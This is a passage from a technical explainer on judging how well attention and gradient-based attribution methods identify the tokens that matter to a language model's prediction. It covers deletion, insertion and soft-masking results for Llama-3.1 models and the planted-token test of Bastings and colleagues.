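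The 2026 paper makes the expected share of tokens kept the same for every method. It raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the resulting scores average a target $\pi$. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 average 0.47, while their squares, 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04, average 0.28. The researchers then average the results over many values of $\pi$.

This makes the comparison fairer, but the results still depend on more than how each method ranks the tokens. Raising scores to a power preserves their order, but two methods with identical rankings can still get different results if their scores are spaced differently. Ordinary deletion curves are still needed to determine which ranking is better.

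### Results on decoder-only models

The 2026 paper reports both kinds of test. Its deletion test removes tokens in steps of 5%, highest-scoring first, and measures how often the predicted label changes, so higher is better. Its insertion test adds the highest-scoring tokens first, and fewer changes relative to the original label are better. The attention scores are raw weights from the last layer. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews (IMDb) and yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), followed by soft-masking averages over five datasets for Llama-3.1-70B:

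| Method | Deletion, IMDb (higher is better) | Deletion, BoolQ | Insertion, IMDb (lower is better) | Insertion, BoolQ | 70B, removal (higher is better) | 70B, retention (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Saliency | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
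| DeepLIFT | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Grad-ELLM (attention and gradients) | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Random | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

On IMDb, attention beat every gradient-based method in both directions, and saliency did slightly worse than random scores in the deletion test. On BoolQ the order reversed, and attention was barely better than random. Mistral-7B showed the same reversal. Gradients therefore do not always identify important words better than attention does, contrary to what the older experiments on LSTMs suggested.

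The reason for the reversal is unclear. To answer a question about a passage, a model has to relate the question to the passage, and it may do much of this before the last layer. Last-layer attention would then point to positions where the model has gathered information instead of the words that supplied it. Testing attention from earlier layers would help check this explanation.

On the 70B model, attention scored higher than all four standard gradient methods on both soft-masking measures. The retention results are fairly credible because every method clearly beat random scores. The removal results are less credible because random scores beat three of the four gradient methods. The researchers argue that their measures don't simply reward evenly spread scores, since random scores are the most even and do poorly. On this model, that argument holds for retention but not for removal.

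### Planted evidence

Researchers can avoid damaged texts by training a model to rely on a token they choose. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), using three datasets, an LSTM and BERT. They invented tokens that never occur in the original texts, inserted them into copies of some texts and labelled those copies according to the tokens. A good explanation of the resulting model should rank these tokens first.

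They planted three kinds of evidence:

- a single token that gives the label;
- a token that gives the label only if a second special token is also present;
- a pair of tokens whose order gives the label.

For the two kinds that involve several tokens, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the token alone would not reveal the label.

Each model was tested on new texts that all contained the planted tokens, to confirm that it relied on them. Accuracy was at least 99.7% in every case. The same kind of model trained only on the original data scored 50%, so no other words in those texts could have revealed the label. Training with the planted tokens lowered accuracy on the ordinary test data by at most 0.6 percentage points.

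They then computed precision and mean rank. Precision is the share of planted tokens among the top $k$, where $k$ is the number planted. Mean rank is how far down the list one must go to find all the planted tokens. If a method ranks two planted tokens first and sixth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 6.

Bastings and colleagues tested gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME. Some of the most popular versions did poorly even on simple evidence, and details such as the choice of baseline could matter a lot. So when attribution scores disagree with attention, the cause could be a badly configured attribution method. Bastings and colleagues did not test attention, but the same test would work for any attention-based explanation.

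A planted token gives only a partial ground truth. A text of 20 tokens has 190 pairs, and knowing that the planted token should rank first determines the order of 19 of them. The test doesn't check the other 171, so two methods could both get a perfect score while ranking the remaining tokens in opposite orders. If two tokens are planted as a pair, the test also doesn't determine which of them should rank first.

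The tested model also learned an unusually simple rule, so a method that finds its one decisive token may still fail on an ordinary review, where the evidence is spread over many words and some of it conflicts. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a method that misses a token known to decide the label can hardly be trusted to find subtler evidence in the same model.
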